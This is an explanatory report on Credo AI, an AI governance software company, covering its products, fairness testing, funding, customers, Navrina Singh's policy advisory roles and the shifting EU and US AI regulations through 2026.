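# Credo AI: the company, its AI governance software and Navrina Singh's policy roles

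## Founding, first product and early funding, 2020–2022

Credo AI is a private American company that sells software for AI governance, which means deciding which AI systems an organisation may use, under what conditions, and who is responsible for the results. Navrina Singh, who had built products at Qualcomm and Microsoft, founded it in March 2020 with the engineer Eli Chen. It is unrelated to Credo Technology Group, a listed chip company whose news appears in the same searches. Most public information about Credo AI comes from the company, its investors and its partners.

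Credo AI sells access to a web-based AI governance platform, which keeps an inventory of a customer's AI systems, assigns risk checks to each one and stores proof that people did the checks. The platform organises this work by use case, one application of AI for one purpose, because the same model can be harmless in one job and risky in another. If a bank wants software to rank job applicants, for example, an employee registers that use case and describes its purpose. The platform then attaches one or more policy packs, Credo AI's name for ready-made sets of requirements that each cover one law or standard. Data scientists test the model, compliance staff document how the team built it and who approved it, and the platform turns this evidence into a report. In Madrona's *Credo AI Founder Navrina Singh on Responsible AI*, a 2023 podcast interview, Singh called the three stages of this process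 context, assurance and translation.

### Governance, testing and audit

A test measures how a model behaves on a set of data, such as how often it is right or whether it makes more mistakes about women than about men. It doesn't settle whether anyone should use the model for hiring, how much error the company will accept or which manager must approve it. In September 2021, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on managing AI risk, Credo AI (2021) replied that existing tools for machine-learning engineers catered to "a very technical definition of governance". The company wanted records that trace a system from conception to production. It also wanted NIST to cover five human matters: the choice of use case, data and evaluation criteria, the diversity of the team, and individual accountability for approvals. The argument is reasonable, but it also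 describes the gap that Credo AI's own product, launched a month later, was meant to fill.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines a bias audit as an assessment of a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, and a compliance audit as a review of whether an organisation has followed its own policies and external rules. An auditor's opinion is credible when the auditor did not build the system and has no stake in the result. A governance platform can store the documents an auditor will ask for, but if the customer picks the tests, uploads the evidence and approves the report, the result is a self-assessment rather than an independent audit. Singh told Madrona that many of the company's enterprise customers were "self-assessing".

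Three documents recur in Credo AI's business:

- **The NIST AI Risk Management Framework** (NIST AI RMF), from January 2023, is voluntary guidance. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish what a system is for and whom it could affect), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (rank the risks and act on them).
- **The EU AI Act** of 2024 is binding law and sets duties by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit. Some other systems, chatbots among them, carry only a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and most systems face few new duties or none.
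- **ISO/IEC 42001**, from December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI: its policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews. An outside body can certify an organisation against it. The certificate concerns the management system and does not vouch for any particular model.

None of the three was final when Credo AI released its first product. The company was betting that such rules would be adopted and that businesses would pay to prepare for them.

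### The founders

Singh grew up in a small town in India and moved to the United States at 19 to study engineering. She spent 12 years at the chip maker Qualcomm in engineering, strategy and product management, according to Mozilla (2020), whose foundation appointed her to its board that June. Her last post at Qualcomm was head of ImpaQt, an incubator where she worked with machine-intelligence startups. She became a director of product development for AI at Microsoft.

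Singh has given more than one account of why she started the company. In Decibel's *Credo AI*, a Q&A from one of her first investors, she dated the idea to 2018, when she was building conversational AI at Microsoft and saw that engineers analysed algorithms "in a vacuum" before releasing them into a far more complicated society. She told Madrona about an earlier project in which robots worked beside people in a manufacturing plant, which raised the question of how to keep those people safe. In The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, a profile from about 2022, the turning point came when she read draft AI rules from the EU, Singapore and Canada and decided that much of what technical people were building was "fundamentally wrong".

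The stories are compatible, and in each Singh complains that compliance staff did not understand AI and engineers did not understand the rules. But they are her own recollections, told while she was promoting a product. In June 2020, Mozilla mentioned her earlier non-profit initiative for building and testing ethical AI tools, which is better evidence that her interest came before the company.

Chen was a co-founder, although some later material mentions only Singh. The company named both founders in its October 2021 launch release, which AIwire published as *Credo AI Emerges from Stealth to Help Organizations Build Ethical AI* (2021), and described Chen as an engineering leader from Netflix and Twitter. It named both again in its 2022 funding announcement, and a Credo AI staff profile gives Chen's title as "CTO and Cofounder". The confusion is understandable because Singh has long used the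 title "founder and CEO", including in releases that credit Chen, and the investor AI Fund listed two co-founders in one version of its profile, *Credo AI*, but only Singh in a later one. Chen has since left, and The Org's database entry *Eli Chen* dates a new job at AI Fund to June 2025.

### The first product

Credo AI ran a trial version in 2021 and launched publicly that October. The software tracked a customer's models, policies, processes and responsible staff, and recorded the decisions behind each AI application from creation to monitoring. Singh told Axios that this record let policy and data science teams agree on "what good looks like", but acknowledged that "good" means "so many different things to everybody" (*A startup wants to build ethical AI from the ground up*, 2021).

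*Credo AI Announces Responsible AI Governance Platform* (2022), an announcement carried by AIwire, described the software in more detail at its general release in April 2022. Product, data science and oversight teams chose the requirements for a use case together. Technical staff then tested the models and data, and the platform converted the results into risk scores for fairness, performance, privacy, security and other areas. Reviewers examined the development process as well as the model, and a separate portal let customers assess AI products from outside suppliers. This process produced audit trails of who had decided what, short fact sheets on each model and use case, and risk and compliance reports with a formal sign-off. Credo AI described in a separate product note how staff from several disciplines reviewed and approved each document, with a log for internal auditors.

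The release contained no formula for turning test results into risk scores, so an outsider could not have known what a score meant. More fundamentally, there were no agreed standards to score against. Singh (2022), in *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that laws were starting to require "fairness" and "transparency" without clear benchmarks for either, and that companies had to invent and justify their own measures. The early platform could therefore show that a system met the requirements its owner had selected, but whether those requirements were the right ones remained a matter of judgement.

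The technical tests ran on Credo AI Lens, a free Python library. Credo AI had made it open source by 26 April 2022, when *Credo AI Announces the World's First Responsible AI Governance Platform* (Singh, 2022) presented it as the platform's companion. In a 2022 talk on Snorkel AI's website, a Credo AI speaker said the company built Lens because developers struggled to find and combine the many open-source tools for responsible AI, and because non-specialists could not read the results.

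Puletti (2023), in *Credo AI Lens™*, explained how it worked. A data scientist wraps a finished model and a set of test data in Lens objects and marks a "sensitive feature" such as sex or race. The user then adds "evaluators", small adapters that let Lens run tests from other libraries, and starts the run. Lens supported five kinds of assessment at that point:

| Assessment | What it examined |
|---|---|
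| Equity | Whether outcomes differ between groups |
| Fairness | Whether the model performs worse for some groups, and whether other data act as a stand-in for the sensitive feature |
| Performance | Accuracy and similar measures, overall and by group |
| Explainability | Which inputs most affect the model's output |
| Data profiling | Descriptive statistics about the data |

Puletti's demonstration used a model that predicts credit default. Lens measured how many of the model's default predictions were correct, how many real defaults the model caught, and whether it caught them equally often in each group. Anyone could run such tests for free. For subscribers, a policy pack specified which tests Lens ran, and one command sent the results to the platform as evidence. The free library led users towards the paid product. Credo AI archived the code on 18 December 2023, according to its *Releases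 · credo-ai/credoai_lens* page, leaving it readable but closed to further changes.

The data science team behind Lens had two people, according to Ian Eisenberg, who was recruiting for Credo AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many readers worry about catastrophic risks from AI. One reader asked whether the work aimed to reduce existential risk, the danger that advanced AI destroys humanity or its future. Eisenberg said that was not its specific aim, because the companies and policymakers Credo AI met cared about issues such as fairness, often for financial reasons. He hoped that firms that learned to build in one ethical requirement would find it easier to add others. He wrote "I don't know honestly" when asked whether better assessment would guard against existential risk.

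### What one fairness number means

The simplest comparison of outcomes between groups is the impact ratio. To calculate it, divide one group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the system selects most often. The following numbers are invented. A hiring model selects 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{40/100}{60/100} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.67$$

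Applicants from group A passed two-thirds as often as those from group B. Under US federal hiring guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so an employer with this result would have needed to explain the difference.

The ratio does not show the cause of the gap. It could be 0.67 because the model penalised group A unfairly, or because fewer applicants from group A held a licence that the job requires. The ratio also does not reflect sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. With 4 selected out of 10 against 6 out of 10, the ratio is still 0.67, but chance could easily account for the gap.

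A perfect ratio can also hide unequal accuracy. Suppose the model selects 50 people from each group, for a ratio of 1.0, but 45 of those from group B can do the job and only 25 of those from group A can. The outcomes are equal, but the model is much less accurate for group A. Singh described this distinction to Congress as one between "parity of outcomes" and "parity of performance". She argued that parity of outcomes matters most for loans, because a loan is a benefit that people want. A cancer detector should find tumours equally well in everyone, but nobody should expect it to diagnose breast cancer as often in men as in women.

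All such measures require knowing which group each person belongs to, and employers often lack that information. New York City passed a law in December 2021 that requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools before use, and Credo AI built a policy pack for it. The OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024) describes how an unnamed recruitment start-up used the pack to comply within two months, with Credo AI staff reviewing the assessment. The start-up had demographic data supplied by the applicants. This is better than guessing from names or photographs, but some people decline to answer, and those who answer may not be typical. The case study includes no impact ratios, so it is evidence that the start-up completed the procedure, but not that its tool was fair.

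### Early funding

By its launch in October 2021, Credo AI had raised $5.5 million from Decibel, Village Global and AI Fund, AI researcher Andrew Ng's venture firm. Databases list this as an October 2021 seed round, but the company described it only as the total raised to date, so the money may have come in earlier and in parts. However, Singh (2022) did call Decibel and AI Fund "Series Seed" investors in *Credo AI Announces $12.8M Series A Funding Round for Responsible AI*.

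Credo AI (2022) announced a further $12.8 million in funding on 17 May 2022, soon after Singh was appointed to a committee that advises the US president on AI. Sands Capital led the round, and Decibel and AI Fund invested again. The company planned to spend the money on the product, a sales team and its policy staff. It also named two customers, Mastercard and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. In its 2021 release, it had described customers without naming them, for example as "one of the largest cloud providers".

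Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its business with the US government, announced an investment in Credo AI on 3 May 2023 and planned to use the company's policy packs in its work for federal clients (Booz Allen, 2023). Washington Technology's *Booz Allen invests in 'responsible' AI company* (2023) and Defense Daily's *Booz Allen's Venture Arm Invests In Company Focused On Ethical AI* reported that the terms were undisclosed. Defense Daily also reported that Credo AI had 27 employees at the time.

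These announcements account for $2.0 million less than Credo AI's own funding total implies. When the company raised $21 million in 2024, it put its funding to date at $41.3 million, which implies $20.3 million before that round. The announced rounds of $5.5 million and $12.8 million come to $18.3 million. Clay's *How Much Did Credo AI Raise?* (2025) lists the 2022 round at $14.8 million, exactly $2.0 million more than announced, while the $33.8 million total in raising.fi's *Credo AI* matches the announced 2022 and 2024 rounds without the seed money. The most likely explanation is that Credo AI received another $2.0 million after the May 2022 announcement, some or all of it from Booz Allen, and that Clay's figure includes it in the 2022 round. No announcement confirms this, but if the company's figures are complete, Booz Allen's first investment cannot have been much more than $2 million.

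## Navrina Singh's government and international advisory roles, 2022–2026

In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce appointed Singh to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). It was the most prominent of several public roles in which she advised on AI rules and standards while running Credo AI, which sells software for complying with them.

### What the committee is

Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NAIAC advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a small White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. Its subjects include American competitiveness, research, jobs, international cooperation and legal accountability. It cannot make rules, and agencies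 do not have to follow its advice. NIST administers the committee, and its reports go to the president and Congress through the Secretary of Commerce.

NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* names the committee's first members. Twelve of the 27 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic. The others came mostly from universities and non-profits, with one from the trade union federation AFL-CIO and one from BSA, a trade association for software companies.

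### Singh's part in its work

MeriTalk reported that the committee first met on 4 May 2022 and set up five working groups, with each member serving on two. It reorganised the groups in its second year and began holding public meetings almost every month. By January 2025, Singh co-chaired the international collaboration group with Victoria Espinel, the head of BSA, according to NAIAC's official membership page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025). The group's other three members came from IBM, the chip maker AMD and the University of California, San Diego. The page doesn't list Singh in any other group.

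The documents show that Singh belonged to a committee that agreed on these recommendations, but not that she wrote or pressed for any particular one. Working groups drafted the first annual report, but NAIAC (2023) presented it as the consensus of the full committee, adding that it did "not necessarily represent the complete opinion of each individual Committee member". The AI safety recommendations in NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) also appeared under all members' names. Members could put separate views on record, and four of them, not including Singh, did so in a joint statement for the first report, published separately in *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023).

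### The reports of 2023

The first report, from May 2023, contained 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. The first action was to support use of the NIST AI RMF, then four months old. NAIAC wanted the president to order at least three agencies to try the framework and report what they had learned within a year. Another body, such as the White House budget office, would then decide whether to extend it to more of the government.

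The committee also suggested encouraging private companies to adopt the framework through training, procurement policies and conditions on federal funding. For example, the budget office could guide agencies to ensure that their contractors had adopted the NIST framework "or a similar framework". This would have been a large change for those contractors, because the framework was voluntary and they would have found it hard to refuse if a government contract depended on it.

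Other recommended actions included increasing funding for NIST's AI work, promoting the framework abroad, appointing a chief responsible AI officer for the federal government and giving the National AI Initiative Office at least six full-time staff.

The committee addressed the framework again in October 2023, in a recommendation titled *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach*. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's publications, lists it beside a paper with almost the same title from a working group on rights-respecting AI. The 2025 membership page does not list Singh in that group, so there is little reason to credit her with this particular recommendation.

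In the same month, the committee said in a statement on existential risk that concern about such risks should not detract from work on AI's existing risks and opportunities. This position was close to the priorities Eisenberg had described at Credo AI.

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI at the end of that October. NAIAC later claimed that the order had put many of its recommendations into practice, including the use of the NIST framework across federal agencies and the appointment of chief AI officers. This is the committee's own account, and the overlap doesn't show that its advice caused the decisions. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending much of its effect, although agencies must still have a chief AI officer, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

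### The 2025 report and the end of Singh's term

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump took office, the committee voted in favour of a draft report to the new administration, as Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) records. In the draft, NAIAC (2025) set out ten priorities:

| Priority | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Workforce | A summit of federal, state and local governments, and help for workers whom AI displaces |
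| Awareness and literacy | A national campaign to teach the basics of AI |
| Education | A version of the NIST framework for schools, and "Education Hackathons" |
| Science | A strategy for federal funding of AI research |
| Health | New federal groups on health data and on health technology spending |
| Government | Full staffing for the National AI Initiative Office, and a testing scheme for AI models similar to the one for cloud services |
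| Small businesses and non-profits | A task force to collect tools, use cases and good practice |
| Governance | Security baselines for AI models, and more money for NIST and its AI Safety Institute |
| AI for the American people | A public consultation, and a large project to solve one problem of national importance |
| Law enforcement | A White House task force on AI-driven threats to personal safety |

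The committee adapted its case to the new president by stressing competitiveness and citing Trump's first-term orders on AI. It also wrongly told him that he had signed its founding law in December 2019, more than a year before the law was enacted. The draft's summary of proposals mentions the NIST framework only under education and omits the 2023 idea of using federal contracts to spread it.

The committee voted in March to finalise the report, which was to go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary and then to the White House, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations*.

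Singh's listed term ended in April 2025. When it added four members in 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that members may serve a second consecutive three-year term if the Secretary agrees. It is unclear whether Singh received a second term, because NIST now provides the membership list only on request.

The committee still exists. GAO counted it among ten federal AI oversight and advisory groups in September 2025. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings, but NIST was still accepting nominations. NIST says it may ask members for advice on Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. That plan recommends removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST framework that the committee first recommended in May 2023.

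### What Singh asked Congress for

Singh's own policy views are much easier to find in her statements to Congress. On 29 September 2022 she testified to the research and technology subcommittee of the House Science Committee. According to Credo AI's newsletter, the other witnesses were Elham Tabassi of NIST, Charles Isbell of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce. Singh appeared as head of Credo AI, and her prepared text did not mention NAIAC.

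Singh's main requests were for AI standards and disclosure laws. She wanted standards and benchmarks that fit particular uses of AI, work across borders and take account of how much a small business can manage. The laws would require organisations to disclose how they buy, build and use AI, which she argued would help produce the standards. Companies were reluctant to publish test results, she said, because they could not tell how their results compared with competitors'. If every company had to report, policymakers could compare approaches, and this could lead to benchmarks that a regulator might later enforce. She also rejected the idea that regulation would drive American companies abroad or cause AI to stagnate, and said the companies she worked with wanted guidance.

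Singh wanted benchmarks, which require many companies to report the same measures, but she also wanted assessors to choose measures to suit each use case and to consult the builder about what counts as acceptable performance. This weakens her argument, because if two banks report different measures of fairness for their loan models, nobody can rank the models by fairness. Her proposal could still work if a regulator set common measures for each use, such as lending or hiring, but she did not say who would set them.

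She went further in November 2023, at one of the AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer organised to prepare legislation. Singh (2023), in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, asked Congress to consider four measures:

- **Mandatory disclosures.** Companies would publish assessments of their AI systems' risks and impacts, explain how they governed the systems before and after release, and report what percentage of investment went to AI safety and governance.
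- **A shared classification of risks.** The Commerce Department would receive more resources to develop it, so that developers and users could assess harms in a consistent way.
- **Assurance sandboxes.** Companies would test their transparency and safety measures in a controlled setting with advice from regulators, and would have a grace period before penalties applied.
- **A federal AI authority.** An independent agency or a cabinet-level official would coordinate national strategy and have the power to regulate AI, including foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

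The last item was the biggest change from 2022. Singh agreed that existing agencies should each oversee AI in their own fields, but thought they might not be able to act early enough on generative AI. The sandbox proposal was more lenient toward companies. It would give them a reason to reveal problems early, but would also delay penalties for systems that might already affect the public.

### International and non-profit roles

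The OECD's *Navrina Singh* confirms that Singh is a member of ONE AI, the expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It classes her as a business representative.

Singh was not a member of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, although Bloomberg has named her as one and several biographies call her an adviser to it. The body sat for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists all 39 members, and Singh is not among them. James Manyika of Google, NAIAC's vice chair, co-chaired the UN body, which gave a presentation to NAIAC on 2 May 2024. It also consulted more than 2,000 people outside its membership. Singh may have advised it through contacts like these.

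The World Economic Forum's *Navrina Singh*, a profile written in 2025 or later, uses the vaguer title "UN AI expert". It also lists her as one of the Forum's Young Global Leaders, a former member of its council on the future of AI, and a former board member of the Mozilla Foundation. NAIAC's biography still listed her on Mozilla's board in May 2023, so she left after that.

### The conflict of interest

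Singh had a commercial interest in the policies she recommended. In May 2023, when NAIAC suggested that federal contractors adopt the NIST framework or something like it, Credo AI was already selling software for following such frameworks. That month, Booz Allen invested in the company and planned to use its policy packs for federal clients. Credo AI's product also helped create the disclosures that Singh wanted Congress to require. She was open about this, telling the House subcommittee that the platform could generate transparency and audit reports. In her Senate statement, she offered Credo AI's "AI Trust Reports" as one way to provide the transparency she was asking for.

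The committee seat also had promotional value. Singh (2022) wrote about it on the company's website the day after the official announcement, in *Credo AI's Founder and CEO Navrina Singh Appointed*.

The usual defence is that such committees are supposed to include industry. NIST describes NAIAC's members as leaders from universities, non-profits, civil society and the private sector, and people who help companies comply with rules know which ones are hard to follow. Other members also had a stake in the outcome. Some worked for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had much larger businesses to protect, and O'Sullivan ran another company that sold software for managing the risks of algorithms. Congress had ordered NIST to write the framework before Singh joined the committee, and anyone can use it for free without buying software.

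This is a good defence of her work on NAIAC, where she was one of 26 people behind the first report. It is less persuasive for her statements to Congress, in which she argued alone for legal duties that would have increased demand for her product. Her arguments may still be right, but because she sells compliance software, they need support from people who don't.

Federal ethics rules for outside advisers depend on how the government appoints them. Special government employees serve as individuals, file confidential financial reports and must stay out of specific matters that would affect their own finances, though they can usually still give general advice on national policy. Representatives speak for an outside group, such as an industry, and are not bound by these rules. NAIAC's public membership page lists Singh's position at Credo AI but not which type of adviser she was.

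## Growth, customers and the changing law, 2023–2026

### The 2024 funding round

By 2024 Credo AI's investors were arguing that large firms face more AI rules than they can follow alone, and so will pay for software that helps. In July 2024 Bloomberg quoted Scott Frederick, a managing partner at Sands Capital, which already owned part of Credo AI, as saying that there were "far too many regulations and guidelines" for a global business to handle by itself. The argument is economically plausible because Credo AI can work out once what a law requires and sell the result to many customers, each of which would otherwise pay its own lawyers and engineers to do the same work. But customers must also believe that ignoring the rules will have consequences for them.

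That month Credo AI announced it had raised $21 million. CrimsoNox Capital, a Singapore venture firm, led the round, and Mozilla Ventures and FPV Ventures also invested for the first time. Sands Capital, Decibel, Booz Allen Hamilton and AI Fund put in more money. Bloomberg reported that the deal valued the company at $101 million, about double its 2022 valuation, and brought its total funding to $41.3 million. Singh had served on the Mozilla Foundation's board before the investment.

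Credo AI said its revenue and headcount had both tripled in a year but gave no further specifics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Credo AI raises $21M to help enterprises deploy AI safely and responsibly*. If headcount tripled from the 27 employees Defense Daily counted in May 2023, the company had roughly 80 by the time of the round. There is no such starting figure for revenue, so the size of the increase is unknown.

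The company planned to spend the money on senior staff, sales and engineering. It does not appear to have raised more since. The recent company news listed beneath its March 2026 press release covers partnerships and an industry award, but no financing. In June 2026 the job site Simplify still said the 2024 round had brought Credo AI's total funding to $41.3 million.

### Customers and case studies

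The best-documented customers are Mastercard, Northrop Grumman, Booz Allen Hamilton and Cisco. Mastercard lists a Credo AI case study on its website. Cisco's lead AI governance architect presented a webinar with Credo AI in June 2025, according to Credo AI's *Watch Our Top Webinars On AI Governance, Risk & Compliance*. Credo AI has named Northrop Grumman as a customer since 2022. Booz Allen is also an investor and gains if Credo AI grows, so its use of the software is weaker evidence of demand.

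In March 2026 Credo AI added PepsiCo, Autodesk and Chevron to its published list of "customers and partners" (Credo AI, 2026). *Credo AI Named No. 6 in Applied AI* (Jana, 2026), a company blog post from the same day, described all three as customers. Neither list includes Northrop Grumman, but both are selective, so it may still be a customer.

Mastercard bought the platform because its proposed uses of generative AI had grown into a queue of hundreds, and each one needed a review. According to Credo AI, an employee who wants to use a new tool fills in a questionnaire that Mastercard designed. The platform uses the answers to assign the request to one of Mastercard's risk categories, then notifies reviewers from teams such as security, legal, privacy and brand. It keeps their comments and decisions as an audit trail. If an outside supplier made the tool, the supplier submits its own documents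 through a separate portal.

People at Mastercard still decide which uses to approve and on what conditions. The software handles the forms, reminders and filing, which is useful when seven departments must review the same request. Credo AI says it "substantially reduced" the time and effort of reviews, but doesn't publish how much time was saved, how many requests reviewers refused or how many problems they found.

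Credo AI reports its boldest numbers for AdeptID, a start-up whose software matches job candidates with vacancies. *How (And Why) AdeptID Achieved EU AI Act Compliance for Talent Matching* reports "100% compliance readiness" and a conformity assessment that was ten times faster. A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements before it goes on sale. AdeptID described its product in a questionnaire, then worked through policy packs on high-risk duties, transparency and technical documentation. It wrote the assessment with guidance from Credo AI, whose staff also reviewed the evidence.

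The 100% figure appears to mean that AdeptID had finished the tasks Credo AI set. It cannot mean that the product met every requirement of the Act, because Credo AI listed three things as still to come: the CE mark (a maker's declaration that its product meets EU rules), registration in an EU database, and the technical standards. The tenfold figure is an estimate by AdeptID's chief data scientist, Brian DeAngelis, who compared the platform with "trying to do it manually". Neither company has published figures for the hours involved.

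AdeptID had earlier used Credo AI's policy pack for New York City's hiring law, according to Credo AI's *Beyond Compliance*, so AdeptID is probably the unnamed recruitment start-up in the OECD's case study. Credo AI called its part in that project a "third-party review", although it had also sold AdeptID the software that organised the evidence.

Two more case studies concern customers that Credo AI does not name:

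- **A global energy company** used the platform to replace spreadsheets and duplicate reviews for more than 500 AI use cases, according to Credo AI's *Unifying AI Governance Across Global Operations at Scale*. It also connected the platform to ServiceNow, the software in which it managed other IT work.
- **A defence contractor** wrote its internal standards into custom policy packs and applied them to more than 100 use cases. In Credo AI's *Establishing Lifecycle AI Risk Management for Defense Operations*, the contractor reviews each one periodically and whenever somebody changes it.

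These figures measure how widely the customers used the software. They are evidence that it can handle a large organisation's inventory, but not that the AI systems in the inventory became safer or fairer. Both pages carry a testimonial from Mastercard and no quotation from the customer they describe.

Credo AI's general advertising makes broader claims than the case studies. Its home page, *The Trust Layer for Enterprise AI*, promises "10x Faster Compliance" and "60% Faster Reviews" without saying who measured either. The first number matches DeAngelis's estimate for one product at one small company. The second may come from an unnamed customer quoted in Credo AI's *Enterprise AI Governance Platform*, who "reduced governance friction by 60%", which is not a measure of review time. A buyer should ask for the original data before relying on either number.

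### What a policy pack can deliver

Credo AI designed its first product for teams that built their own models and could test them. Generative AI changed the customers' problem because any employee could now use another company's chatbot. In 2023 Credo AI responded with GenAI Guardrails, a set of rules and controls for such tools. It also offered a registry of AI bought from suppliers. Jana explains both as a response to "shadow AI", AI that staff use without their employer's knowledge.

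A bank can test its own credit model for fairness because it has the model and the data. It has much less access to a supplier's chatbot, so it must rely more on the supplier's documents, limits on what staff may do with the tool, and a record of who approved it. Credo AI archived Lens, its free testing library, in December of the same year. The company has not publicly linked the two decisions, but both moved its business from testing models towards managing paperwork and approvals.

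By mid-2026 the company offered policy packs for the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, a type of audit report on how a service company protects data. Credo AI's *Comply with emerging regulations* promised "full alignment" with the EU AI Act and "complete" compliance with the NIST AI RMF. The same page still described the EU AI Act as a proposal, two years after it became law.

The promises also treat a binding law, a voluntary framework and a certifiable standard as if they were alike. Software can help with all three, but it cannot deliver the final result for any of them:

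| Document | What the software can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Help sort systems by risk, organise technical documents and keep records | Settle whether a system is legal, which is up to regulators and courts |
| NIST AI RMF | Turn the guidance into tasks and record who did them | Provide an official certificate, because NIST offers none |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Gather policies, risk assessments and review records for an auditor | Certify the organisation, which takes an outside certification body |

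*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) warns against treating the three frameworks as interchangeable. The EU AI Act applies to a particular AI system and to a company's role in making or using it. An ISO certificate covers neither, so a company that holds one could still sell a hiring tool that breaks EU law. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

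Shared software is still useful because one piece of evidence can serve several purposes. A company that documents how a recruiter can overrule its hiring model could use that document for the EU AI Act, a NIST-based review and an ISO audit. The company would avoid writing it three times, but the document would still have to meet a different requirement each time. Jana's post for Credo AI ends with a disclaimer that its information is not legal advice and that readers are responsible for consulting a lawyer.

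### The law since 2024

Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE named four measures that were creating demand when Credo AI raised its $21 million: the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, New York City's hiring law and Colorado's AI Act. By August 2026 Trump had revoked the executive order, Colorado had replaced its act and the EU had postponed the main part of its law. New York City's requirement for an annual bias audit had changed little.

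**The executive order.** Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed his own three days later, as Baker McKenzie's *United States* records. This mattered less to private customers than it might seem. ISACA's *The Tangled Web of Executive Orders on AI* points out that such orders apply to the federal government and not necessarily to private industry. Arnold & Porter's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) advised companies that use AI to "stay the course" on governance, because the order did not change the other federal, state and foreign laws they had to follow. An analyst at the research firm Celent made a similar point about banks in American Banker's *Trump ditched Biden's executive order on AI. What changes?*

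Law firms also earn money from compliance, but the reasoning is sound, because a bank that discriminates in lending breaks the law whether or not the president has signed an order on AI. Revoking Biden's order was a bigger problem for sales to the government, because the order had given agencies a direct reason to manage AI risk. Booz Allen had planned to use Credo AI's policy packs in that market.

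**The EU AI Act.** The European delay affected Credo AI's commercial customers more directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before most high-risk duties were due to start. Its preamble cites late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also states that all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027 under the original schedule.

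The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains the dates for labelling AI-generated content:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
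| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| The same labels, for systems that went on sale later | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

A company with a hiring tool therefore gained 16 months. That should delay purchases of compliance software rather than cancel them, but a delay can still hurt a start-up that last raised money in 2024. Customers who have seen one deadline move may also wait to see whether the next one does. *Workplace AI* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, advises employers against waiting and presents the delay as a chance to "get the groundwork done".

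Some of the changes may reduce demand permanently. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets small and medium-sized companies provide technical documentation on a simplified form that the European Commission must create. AdeptID, which has fewer than 200 employees, used a Credo AI policy pack for this documentation. A similar company may now decide that the official form is enough. The amendments also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough with a weaker duty to take measures to support their understanding.

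Colorado's original AI Act, from 2024, was especially helpful to Credo AI because a company accused of breaking it could use compliance with the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a defence. Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so companies that had prepared for that defence had to start again with a different statute.

### A different sales message

Credo AI has gradually stopped presenting regulation as the main reason to buy. When it announced its 2024 funding round, Singh said companies were under pressure to "navigate a complex web of regulations". By June 2025 the company was promoting its webinar *Tracking Enterprise AI Adoption and Innovation Through Governance* by saying that governance was "no longer just a compliance checkbox" but a "business enabler". That August it launched an advisory service, and Singh said in the announcement that AI "can't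 create business value without ironclad trust". In October Jana (2025) wrote that the company had never built its platform for "compliance exercises", which is hard to reconcile with its long history of selling policy packs.

The EU delay cannot have started this change, because the European Commission did not propose the delay until November 2025. The revocation of Biden's order may have contributed. A simpler explanation is that more managers will pay for software that helps them use AI quickly than for software that only helps them avoid a fine. The new message also still applies if the law changes, although it is harder to prove. Customers can check whether they have completed a required document more easily than they can tell how much of their profit came from better governance.

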